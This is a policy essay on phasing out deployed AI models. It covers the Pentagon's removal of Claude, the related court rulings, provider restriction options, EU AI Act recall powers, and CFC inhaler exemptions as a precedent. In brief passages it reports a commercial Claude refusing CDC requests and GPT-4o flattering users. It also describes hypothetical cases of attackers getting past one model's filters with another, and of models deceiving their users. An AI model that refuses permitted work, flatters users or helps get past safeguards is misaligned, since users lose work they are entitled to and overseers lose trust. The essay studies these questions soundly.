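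The second memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Davies did not explain the change, but a week earlier the court had blocked the Pentagon from using that label while leaving it free to change suppliers. Removing the phrase probably made the order easier to defend in court.

Together the two memos added 33 days to Hegseth's original period. Every unit got the extra days, whether or not it had an alternative to Claude, and none had to submit a plan. Exempting the few systems hardest to convert would have kept the original date for everyone else.

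It is unclear whether Davies granted any exemptions. Michael mentioned none when he told reporters in September that about 90% of the work was complete. If the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, as it announced, no exemption could still have been in force by then. The extra 33 days may have made some requests unnecessary.

### How the order reached contractors

Much of the allotted time passed before the people who had to remove the software were told to do so. The Air Force issued its order, which was less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after the second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) wrote to its contractors on 9 July. The contractors had to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. The laboratory reserved the last four weeks for paperwork and contract changes.

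That letter went out 98 days into the 180-day period that began with the April memo. The contractors had 54 days for the removal, and the laboratory kept the remaining 28 in reserve. Some contractors had received an earlier notice, and all of them could have read about the ban in February. But a company that waited for formal instructions before spending money had less than two months to complete a nominally six-month phaseout.

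The inventory was itself difficult. Contractors reported through an online form, but some could depend on Claude through another company's software without knowing it, so an honest report could be incomplete. Breaking Defense pointed out that the laboratory's wording covered products and services from Anthropic and all its subsidiaries and affiliates.

Other companies had acted long before they had to. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures stopped using Claude for defence work and began to replace it in the first days after the ban. Hegseth's post had banned all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military, and the Pentagon only later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. In the meantime, more than 100 corporate customers contacted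 Anthropic with doubts and fears about staying with it.

Trade associations for government contractors told the court about terminated contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray". They complained in particular that nobody had explained what to do about products made with Claude's help. A program written with Claude's help, for example, may keep working after the model is gone, as the payroll software in the earlier example would. An order to remove an AI system has to state whether it also covers products made with the system or only the model itself.

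### Replacing Claude

New suppliers signed up quickly, but putting their models to work took much longer. Elon Musk's xAI gained approval for classified use in the week of the ban, and OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

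An official told Air Force Times that staff were in some cases using Microsoft Excel to query large datasets by hand, which Claude had done for them before. The official considered the change wasteful but said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Programmers had widely used Claude Code and were frustrated to lose it, though another senior official thought they shouldn't have relied on one tool.

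Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not explain what the percentage measured, which could be systems, users or requests. The remaining tenth could be trivial or could contain the uses hardest to replace. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". He also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake and said it now wanted several.

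On 5 October, 39 days after Hegseth's original date and six days after the final deadline, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Removal had taken longer than planned because Claude was in several different systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on the BBC's report.

Officials and suppliers say the change did no harm. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS in October that the switch had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir is the contractor responsible for Maven, so neither man was likely to report a failure.

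An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent gave a less flattering comparison. The official pays for Claude at home and reported being able to do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government computers. The official blamed the government's platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is not a fair test of the replacement models. It is still useful evidence alongside the assurances of those who managed the change, because it comes from someone who does the work.

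No publicly known military operation failed because Claude was gone, and the Pentagon seems to have avoided operational collapse. It is harder to tell whether the work got worse. Intelligence analysts might miss a pattern they would have found before, just as doctors can miss growths in a clinic that stays open. Outsiders can't measure this because the system is classified.

### Conflicting court rulings

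The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. One of the laws defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, the day Hegseth's six months would have ended. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The written case for the designation was a four-page memo that Michael signed off after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. But neither side disputed in court that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was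 running on the Pentagon's systems.

Lin also cited the government's conduct in the order. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April several agencies were discussing or beginning to use an earlier Mythos model.

In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but did not want to force the government to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, Federal Times reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable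 to designate a company that refused to allow certain military uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. It also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

Some of that worry remains even though Lin found that Anthropic has no remote switch. A model's training can lead it to refuse a task without any action by the company. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners corrected the problem. However, the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it and could look for such refusals. The danger is also a stronger reason to change suppliers than to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

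After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a review by the full appeals court. The dispute had little effect on the removal. Lin's August ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), and a week later a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Contractors were in a harder position because they were paying to remove software that a court might later allow them to use again.

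### The two cases compared

The two withdrawals differed in speed partly because of who controlled the running model. Anthropic served Fable 5 to its customers and could end that service in an evening. The Pentagon and its contractors ran Claude on systems Anthropic could not reach, so they could keep using it while they tested replacements, even after breaking with the supplier. Depth of use also mattered, since Fable 5 had been out for three days and Claude had been in defence work for about two years.

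| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None; the order took effect on arrival | Six months, later extended by 33 days |
| Scope | The order covered foreign nationals; Anthropic cut off all users | All Pentagon systems and contractors' defence work |
| Exemptions | None at first; Mythos 5 returned to over 100 US organisations after two weeks | Possible for mission-critical work without an alternative; unclear whether any were granted |
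| Substitutes | Older Claude models, available at once | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, still in testing after three months; some manual work |
| Time to completion | Hours; general access returned after 19 days | 220 days, from 27 February to 5 October |

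## Who decides on withdrawal and how the timetable is set

Both withdrawals in 2026 removed whole models, but a provider that controls access can usually restrict a model more narrowly. An early partial restriction can remove much of the danger while deployers move their work elsewhere.

### Measures short of shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of restriction, drawing on an earlier list of safety controls. It covers only models that companies offer as a service.

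| What the provider restricts | Examples | Danger it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block abusive accounts, or serve only an approved list | Misuse by people the provider can tell apart from others |
| Rate of use | Cap the number of requests per hour | Harm that grows with volume, such as mass disinformation |
| Functions | Filter dangerous outputs, or stop the model setting its own sub-goals | One harmful capability |
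| Kinds of use | Prohibit high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from other software | Failures that matter only in some settings |
| All access | Take the model off the market, power it off or delete it | Dangers that no narrower measure contains |

A provider can combine these measures. In one of the paper's examples, a company finds that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. It keeps the model running for an approved list of safety-critical customers, which could include hospitals, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

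In another example, a company raises its hourly limit on requests. The change makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and some users set them to destabilise a small country's government and steal chip designs. The company restores the old limit, but exempts customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services. It spends several months identifying the culprits, then raises the limit again. Safety-critical customers without an exemption have to discuss fallbacks with the company during the emergency, so the list of exempt customers is most useful if the provider draws it up beforehand.

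Limiting access to approved customers can also fail. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a leaked model that helps attackers get past the filters on another company's model and extract instructions for making airborne rabies. That company considers keeping access open to approved customers, but the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts, so it shuts everyone out.

Deployers can apply the same idea themselves. Suppose the hospital that sorts referrals with a language model receives 1,000 a week, and 80 of them mention heart symptoms. Staff could sort those 80 by hand from the first day and leave the other 920 to the model while the hospital tests a substitute. This would remove most of the known danger for less than a tenth of the work of sorting every referral by hand. The hospital would also have to check a sample of the 920, because some patients describe heart trouble in unusual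 words and a model that is wrong about one complaint may be wrong about others.

Partial restrictions work poorly when nobody can tell which requests are dangerous. For example, a filter for malicious code does little to stop a model from deceiving its users at unpredictable moments.

O'Brien and colleagues expected providers to become more reluctant to restrict their models as more customers depended on them. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers could build on either. To make later restrictions easier, the paper recommends that contracts give providers the right to restrict their models and require fallback plans for safety-critical uses. It adds that limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

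### What providers promise

Anthropic once had an explicit rule for deployed models that turned out to need stronger safeguards than it could install immediately. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, it would first use interim measures, such as blocking some responses or switching to a weaker model in one subject area. Among equally safe measures, it would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. If interim measures were not enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready.

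Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, explains that the old policy promised to bring the risk from Anthropic's models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also publishes reports on whether the benefits justify each risk.

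The argument applies more strongly to training new models than to withdrawing old ones. A developer that stops training may fall behind permanently, while one that moves customers to last year's model for a month loses some revenue and probably some customers. But a deployer can no longer assume that a fixed level of risk will trigger a withdrawal, so withdrawals are harder to predict.

Providers give notice when they retire models for commercial reasons, usually because a newer model has replaced them. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice in its developer documentation. In July 2023 OpenAI gave about six months' notice for a group of older models, including text-davinci-003, and in April 2025 it gave three months for a preview of GPT-4.5.

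These periods suit customers who can switch models by changing a line of code and running some tests. They are too short for the rare-tumour tool in the earlier example, which would take 14 weeks, or 98 days, to replace. With 60 days' notice and a safe stop of two weeks, the hospital would still have 24 days without cover. The notice periods also don't cover emergencies, when a provider may have to act the same day.

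### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o shows how users' dependence on a model can change the timetable for withdrawing it. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu without a transition period. Developers who paid for direct access kept GPT-4o, so the change mainly affected people who used the app.

Many users protested. Some had built working habits around the model, and others missed its warm manner and described the loss in personal terms. Within about a day, Sam Altman said paying subscribers would get the model back, and by the following week it was on their menu by default. He promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

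On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that figure counted free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, it understated how much subscribers relied on the model. Still, the protest had delayed what was going to be an overnight removal by six months, and by then most people had stopped using the model.

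OpenAI removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so putting it back seemed to do little harm. A safety withdrawal would have been harder to reverse, and users' protests would have been a poor reason to reverse it. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had undone an update to the same model within days because it made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. People may grow attached to a model partly because of the behaviour that makes it unsafe. Decision-makers can learn from these users' complaints that they will miss the model, but not whether an essential service would fail without it.

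### Powers under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, governments can order the removal of an AI system under the AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses. *Article 3* of the Act, published online by the European Commission, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it.

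A legal withdrawal, like the Montreal Protocol's ban on production, ends new supply, but a hospital that already runs its own copy of a model may keep using it until a recall. The distinction between new supply and existing use is less clear for a model sold as a service, because the provider generates each answer on request.

| Power or duty | Who acts | Time allowed | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
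| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules | Provider | Immediate action | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Order the correction, withdrawal or recall of a system that breaks the rules | National authority | At most 15 working days | 2 August 2026 |
| Order action on a high-risk system that follows the rules but is still dangerous | National authority | The authority decides | 2 August 2026, but high-risk rules start later |
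| Request the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | European Commission | No fixed period | 2 August 2026 |

The provider's duty under the European Commission's *Article 20* begins as soon as the provider has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the rules. The provider must also tell deployers. High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as recruitment, and safety components of products such as medical devices. The duty was due to start in August 2026 for listed uses. But standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products.

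The European Commission's *Article 79* already requires a national authority to evaluate an AI system it suspects of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds a breach, it gives the operator no more than 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system, or less if the law on that type of product sets a shorter period. If the operator does too little, the authority can ban or restrict the system. Other countries and the Commission then usually have three months to object.

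Fifteen working days is about three weeks, so a recall of the rare-tumour tool would leave the hospital without cover for nine weeks. The article has no separate period for deployers who need a substitute. The authority could instead order a correction and leave the tool running, but that helps only if the provider can repair the tool in time.

National authorities currently have few grounds to order a withdrawal. They must first find a breach, and most of the detailed requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until the end of 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Article 82* describes a separate power over high-risk systems that meet every requirement and still endanger people. This power would cover dangers nobody foresaw when writing the requirements, but it too probably has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

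The European Commission oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Article 93* allows it to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the national procedure, this one has no fixed deadline, so the Commission could agree to a phaseout in steps.

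The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office sole authority over many systems built on a model from the same provider. National authorities oversee the exceptions, which include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. If the AI Office finds a breach, it must allow "a reasonable period" for compliance. It can then charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. This leaves more room for an orderly phaseout than the 15-day limit, provided the Office considers deployers' needs when it decides what is reasonable.

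A law can prohibit one use of an AI system and leave the rest of the system available. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider of a general image generator may keep selling it if reasonable safeguards reliably prevent such images. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the prohibited purpose. For example, a design studio may keep using a poorly protected generator for furniture catalogues, even though the provider has to fix the generator or stop selling it.

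### Systems already in use

The Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified in 2026 that one lawful sale before the relevant date also exempts later sales of the same type and model. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

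General-purpose models have a shorter transition. Those on the market before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a compilation of the amended Act.

Private deployers can thus keep using an old recruitment tool indefinitely if its provider leaves the design unchanged. This prevents a sudden loss of working systems, but it also gives the provider a reason not to improve a weak tool, because a major redesign would trigger the full requirements. The outright prohibitions apply to both old and new systems. Authorities may have to rely on different laws, such as those on discrimination or medical devices, to address other dangers in an unchanged older system.

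### Powers in the United States

The US government carried out both of its 2026 withdrawals under laws written for other purposes. Those laws let officials act quickly, but neither legal route included a timetable for civilian deployers or an agreed test for letting a model return to use.

Some agencies have more suitable powers in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a medical device that is likely to cause serious injury or death, including one that runs on AI. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. In a 2025 memo, the White House told federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacked required safeguards, unless they obtained a waiver.

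### Why public bodies cancel systems

Public bodies began abandoning automated systems long before these laws. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), written for the charity Carnegie UK, examined 61 systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled or paused. The most common factor was that the agency itself doubted the system worked. Protests, press investigations and lawsuits also played a part, often in the same case.

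Agencies have less to lose by dropping a tool they doubt is useful, so these cancellations were probably easier than removing a system that works well but is dangerous. Contested cases also leave more public traces than quiet ones, so the study is a better guide to what prompts cancellations than to how often they happen.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 cases in which organisations gave up an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. In a typical campaign, someone discovers a problem, investigates its cause, publicises it and argues with the organisation, which then decides to give up the system and finally stops using it. Campaigns often go back and forth between these phases. The organisation may still be arguing that nothing is wrong during much of the time it could use to prepare for withdrawal.

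Both studies cover why organisations stop using a system in more detail than how the work continued. One case suggests that an available substitute matters more than a long notice period. In August 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set school-leavers' grades after their exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The model lowered many of the grades that teachers had proposed, and after four days of protest the government abandoned the results. Officials could replace them so quickly because the teachers' grades were already on file. The quick switch caused trouble for universities, which had to find places for thousands of extra students.

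### The Montreal Protocol's timetable

The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol set a series of limits on CFCs before they had a complete substitute. Each limit was a percentage of a baseline, which for developed countries was consumption in 1986, the year before the treaty. Because that year had already passed, these countries could not raise their allowances by using more CFCs before the cuts began.

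| Agreement | Limits for developed countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from July 1989; 20% cut from July 1993; 50% cut from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut in 1995; 85% cut in 1997; end of production and consumption in 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut in 1994; end of production and consumption in 1996 |

A country that consumed 1,000 tonnes in 1986 could therefore consume at most 1,000 a year once the freeze began, 250 in 1994 and, apart from exemptions, none from 1996. Strictly, the treaty weights each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy, so a tonne of a more harmful CFC uses more of the allowance. Developing countries followed later, freezing consumption in 1999 at their average for 1995 to 1997, halving it by 2005, cutting it by 85% by 2007 and ending it in 2010.

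The limits on CFCs applied to each country's total, so governments and companies could replace the easiest uses first. Harder uses had until the final date. Makers of substitutes knew years ahead that the CFC market would disappear.

Since 1990 the treaty has also required the Parties to reassess the controls at least every four years, using expert reports on the science, environmental effects, available technology and costs. The Parties try to agree on any adjustment by consensus, but a two-thirds majority can adopt one if it includes most developing and most developed countries. In 2007 they used an adjustment to bring forward the end of HCFCs, the transitional replacements, from 2040 to 2030 for developing countries.

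Annual reporting made the intermediate limits work as warnings. A developed country that missed its 1994 limit still had two years before the ban, and the other Parties could see that it was behind. The Pentagon had no such check on its removal of Claude. It had a single deadline, which it moved twice.

A similar freeze would be easy to apply to AI. On the first day, the authority or provider would forbid new workflows on the model but let existing ones continue. Dependence on the model would stop growing, and no current service would be disrupted.

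The percentage cuts are harder to copy without a comparable unit. If a regulator told a hospital to cut its requests by 75%, the hospital could drop the discharge letters and report success while its two tumour plans a month remained without a substitute. It would make more sense to set a date for each group of workflows:

1. From the first day, no new workflows.
2. Within a month, a list of existing workflows and an end to those that staff can do unaided.
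3. Within three months, a move to substitutes wherever tested ones exist.
4. By the final date, the removal of everything else, after a trial run without the system.

The periods here are illustrative, and a real schedule would depend on the danger and on how long substitutes take to test. A single deadline is simpler and may be better when every deployer uses the system in the same way and a good substitute is ready. A phased schedule requires inventories and inspections, which in a small organisation could take longer than removing the system. Phasing suits dangers that build up gradually, as ozone loss did. But if one more day of access could help someone make a biological weapon, the provider has to block that function immediately, and only the harmless uses can follow a schedule.

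### Evidence that should change the dates

New evidence of harm is a reason to bring a phaseout date forward, as it was for CFCs. The early arrival of a substitute is another, even if the danger has not grown, because it removes the reason for waiting. An AI phaseout may also rely on a temporary filter or an approved list of users. If attackers get past it, that is a reason to bring the date forward too, because the remaining period is less safe than the people who set the timetable assumed.

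Delaying a withdrawal requires evidence about a particular workflow. The most convincing evidence would be a trial in which the deployer switched the system off for a few hours and found that the fallback could not keep people safe. A count of unhappy users, as in the GPT-4o case, is much weaker evidence. Only the workflow that failed the trial should get extra time, and the deployer should keep the interim restrictions in place. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol similarly kept the 1996 date for CFCs and granted exemptions for the hardest uses.

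Reversing a withdrawal should require evidence about the fault that led to it. A few months without incidents do not show that a model has become safe, since the restrictions may have prevented them. Someone other than the provider should repeat the test that the model failed and check that the repair has not caused new faults.

Medical trials already have different rules for stopping and restarting. O'Brien and colleagues describe how, during the COVID-19 vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. To resume, the company needed an investigation and a recommendation from the board, which regulators then reviewed. AstraZeneca needed approval in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom to continue one of its trials. Unlike pausing a vaccine trial, which delays a future benefit, pausing a deployed AI system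 can interrupt a service people already use. An authority that makes restarting slow must therefore choose more carefully which functions to stop.

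## The essential-use test and the case of CFC inhalers

In 1992, the Parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to ban CFC production in developed countries from 1996 and adopted Decision IV/25, a test for deciding which uses could continue. Over the next two decades, they applied it mostly to asthma inhalers.

### The four conditions

TEAP explained the test to governments in UNEP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005). It has four conditions:

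1. The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life.
2. There is no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.
3. Users have taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and its emissions.
4. Existing stocks, including recycled material, cannot supply enough of the chemical at the quality needed.

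A use is essential if it meets conditions 1 and 2, but factories may make more of the chemical for it only if it also meets conditions 3 and 4. For example, the Parties allowed no new halon production in developed countries for 1994, even though putting out fires is necessary for safety, because most applications had a feasible alternative and existing stocks held enough halon.

Under the test, the Parties judged each use of CFCs, regardless of who the user was. They gave laboratories a general exemption to use newly made CFCs for analytical work, but not for their refrigerators or air conditioning. Medicine had no blanket exemption either. TEAP recommended CFCs for inhalers that treat asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, but not for certain other medical aerosols.

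Companies had to apply through a government, which nominated the use to the Parties and requested a certain tonnage for a certain year. Even after the Parties agreed, the manufacturer had to find a supplier willing to make the chemical, because an exemption permitted production without requiring it.

### Inhaler exemptions from 1996 to 2015

A metered-dose inhaler is a small pressurised can that releases a measured puff of medicine to inhale. One CFC pushed the medicine out of the can, and another dissolved it or held it in suspension. Manufacturers found CFCs hard to replace because the particles of medicine must be the right size to reach the airways, according to the European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998). The Commission thought asthma probably killed 16,000 people a year in Europe, so inhalers easily met the first condition. They continued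 to meet it, but the exemptions ended because CFC-free products became available for one drug after another, and inhalers no longer met the second condition.

The Parties approved the first inhaler exemptions in 1994, for production in 1996 and 1997. UNEP's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* gives the total for each year, most of it for inhalers:

| Year | CFCs exempted (tonnes) |
|---|---|
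| 1996 | 13,870 |
| 1998 | 11,989 |
| 2001 | 6,793 |
| 2004 | 7,720 |
| 2005 | 3,321 |
| 2007 | 1,928 |
| 2009 | 682 |
| 2010 | 2,488 |
| 2012 | 908 |

These figures are upper limits, and the early ones were generous. The Parties exempted 13,531 tonnes for 1997. Global use of CFCs in inhalers peaked that year at about 10,000 tonnes, according to EFCTC's *Succes for the Replacement of CFCs by HFCs in Pharmaceutical Aerosols*, an industry summary of a report by TEAP's medical committee.

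In 1997 the Parties required every government that wanted CFCs for inhalers to submit a transition plan by January 1999. TEAP thought at the time that developed countries might need very little CFC for inhalers by 2005. The European Community forecast in its plan that its patients would need none by 2003. It proposed to withdraw CFCs from one product or group of drugs at a time, once patients had enough acceptable alternatives.

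Both forecasts were too optimistic. The exempted total rose by 14% between 2001 and 2004, and the European Community still had an exemption for 1,885 tonnes for 2004, according to UNEP's *Annex I*. Some of that went into inhalers for export, since European factories sold about a quarter of their output abroad. But a government with a plan could keep requesting CFCs as long as it judged that patients needed them.

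In 2000 the Parties made it harder for new products to use the exemption. A CFC inhaler approved after 31 December 2000 had to meet the first two conditions on its own, while inhalers already on the market kept their status. The Parties defined a product by its brand or company, active ingredient and strength, so a new strength of an old drug counted as a new product.

Three years later the Parties demanded an end date for CFCs in inhalers of salbutamol, the common reliever drug that Americans call albuterol. From the start of their 2005 meeting, they would authorise no CFCs for a developed country that had not submitted a plan for ending its own use of CFC salbutamol inhalers, including the date when it would stop requesting CFCs for them. In 2005 the Parties also asked when governments would propose rules against most of the remaining CFC inhalers, according to UNEP's *Review of essential-use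 decisions* (2008).

Between 2004 and 2005 the exempted total fell by 4,399 tonnes, the largest drop in any year. The demand for a date probably helped, but so did the growing choice of CFC-free inhalers and pressure on manufacturers to use up their stocks.

In the United States, a drug's exemption ended when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) removed the drug from a list of essential uses. FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* removed albuterol in 2005 because two albuterol inhalers without CFCs had become available. Companies could sell albuterol inhalers containing CFCs until 31 December 2008. FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designation (Flunisolide, etc.)* (2010) removed seven other drugs and combinations. The last US inhaler exemption covered production in 2010, according to the Federal Register's *Protection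 of Stratospheric Ozone* (2014).

The total rose again in 2010 because developing countries' own ban took effect that year and they had to apply for exemptions for the first time. They stopped applying as their regulators approved alternatives. In July 2014 IPAC, an association of inhaler manufacturers, noted that only one Party was still applying. That Party was China, which received an exemption for 182.61 tonnes for 2015 under UNEP's *Decision XXVI/2*. IPAC expected 2015 to be the last year of inhaler exemptions.

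### Whether inhalers still met the test

The first CFC-free albuterol inhaler went on sale in 1996, the first year of the exemption, and a second followed in 2001, according to *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols*. American pharmacies nonetheless sold CFC albuterol until the end of 2008. From 1996 to 2008, the Parties exempted about 94,600 tonnes of CFCs in total.

Some patients could also use dry powder inhalers, which need no propellant because the patient's own breath draws in the medicine. By 1998 these devices made up as much as 85% of inhalers in parts of northern Europe, while pressurised inhalers still had about 80% of the European market as a whole. Some patients may not have been able to switch, but the difference suggests that doctors' habits, as well as technical limits, kept CFC inhalers in use.

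The FDA kept a product on the essential list until CFC-free products adequately served patients. It had reason to wait after the first substitute appeared, because one company's inhaler might not suit everyone or be available in sufficient numbers. Dooley (2006), in *The Beat*, reported that the new inhalers were still in short supply and could cost up to three times as much as the old ones. But the exemption also gave companies a reason not to make more substitutes, since some manufacturers were reluctant to switch fully while the cheaper CFC inhalers remained on sale.

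By then the main question was whether the substitutes were economically feasible for Americans with low incomes and no health insurance. In *Economics of ‘Essential Use Exemptions’ for Metered-dose Inhalers under the Montreal Protocol*, DeCanio and Norman (2007) examined the effects of granting or refusing further exemptions and concluded that government policies and company programmes could make the phaseout economically feasible without compromising anyone's treatment.

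On this view, a substitute that poor patients can't afford may still be economically feasible if someone else can pay the difference. This reading of the second condition is reasonable, since otherwise a high price could keep a harmful product in use indefinitely. DeCanio and Norman showed that such help was possible, but a regulator that ends an exemption on those grounds also has to make sure the help reaches patients.

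### What the US ban cost patients

The ban removed cheap generic inhalers and left patients with branded ones. Anupam Jena, Oliver Ho, Dana Goldman and Pinar Karaca-Mandic measured the effect in a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using private insurance records from 2004 to 2010 for 109,428 adults and 37,281 children with asthma. RAPS's *FDA Ban on CFCs in Asthma Inhalers Raised Costs* summarised the study.

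| Period | Patient's average payment per albuterol prescription |
|---|---|
| 2004 | $13.60 |
| Immediately after the ban | $25.00 |
| End of 2010 | $21.00 |

The researchers then estimated how the price affected use, adjusting for patients' age, sex, other illnesses and the average charge in their drug plan. A $10 increase lowered albuterol use by 0.92 percentage points among adults and 0.54 points among children. It had no measurable effect on asthma-related hospital stays, emergency visits or outpatient appointments.

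These results suggest that most insured patients paid more but kept taking their medicine. They do not fully isolate the ban's effect, because albuterol use had been falling since 2004. The larger limitation is that everyone in the study had private insurance. According to Scientific American, an estimated 20% of asthma patients had no insurance. These patients faced the full price, which rose from about $13 for a generic inhaler to more than $50, according to the journal's editors, quoted in OINDP News' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015). MDedge's *Albuterol costs soared after CFC inhaler ban* reported that Jena and colleagues called for more research on this group.

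Health plans could cover branded inhalers without charging families more. *Impact of Copayment Changes on Children's Albuterol Inhaler Use and Costs* compared four plans during the switch away from CFC inhalers. Two raised what families paid, and the other two kept charging the generic rate.

Critics thought the ban harmed patients. The pharmacist Leslie Hendeles told Scientific American that the decision was "political, not medical or scientific". The editors of *JAMA Internal Medicine* thought the ban undeniably benefited drug companies but considered its ecological benefit unclear. That doubt has some force, because inhalers used far less CFC than refrigeration and aerosols once had. But the last users of any banned chemical can argue that their share is negligible, and regulators who always agreed would never complete a phaseout.

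The opposite complaint, that the exemption lasted too long, is hard to defend for the late 1990s, when there was only one CFC-free albuterol inhaler. It is more convincing for the years after 2001, when there were two and exempted quantities stopped falling. But the shortages of 2006 suggest an immediate ban would have left some people without medicine. The FDA could probably have announced an end date earlier and given manufacturers the same roughly three years to increase production.

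Ending the exemption earlier would not have solved the problem of price. Insured patients paid more, and some uninsured patients may have gone without treatment, though the study can't show how many. A longer exemption would have kept the cheap inhalers on sale, but the FDA could also have ended it on time if the government or insurers had covered the extra cost for patients who couldn't pay.

### Exemption rules for AI

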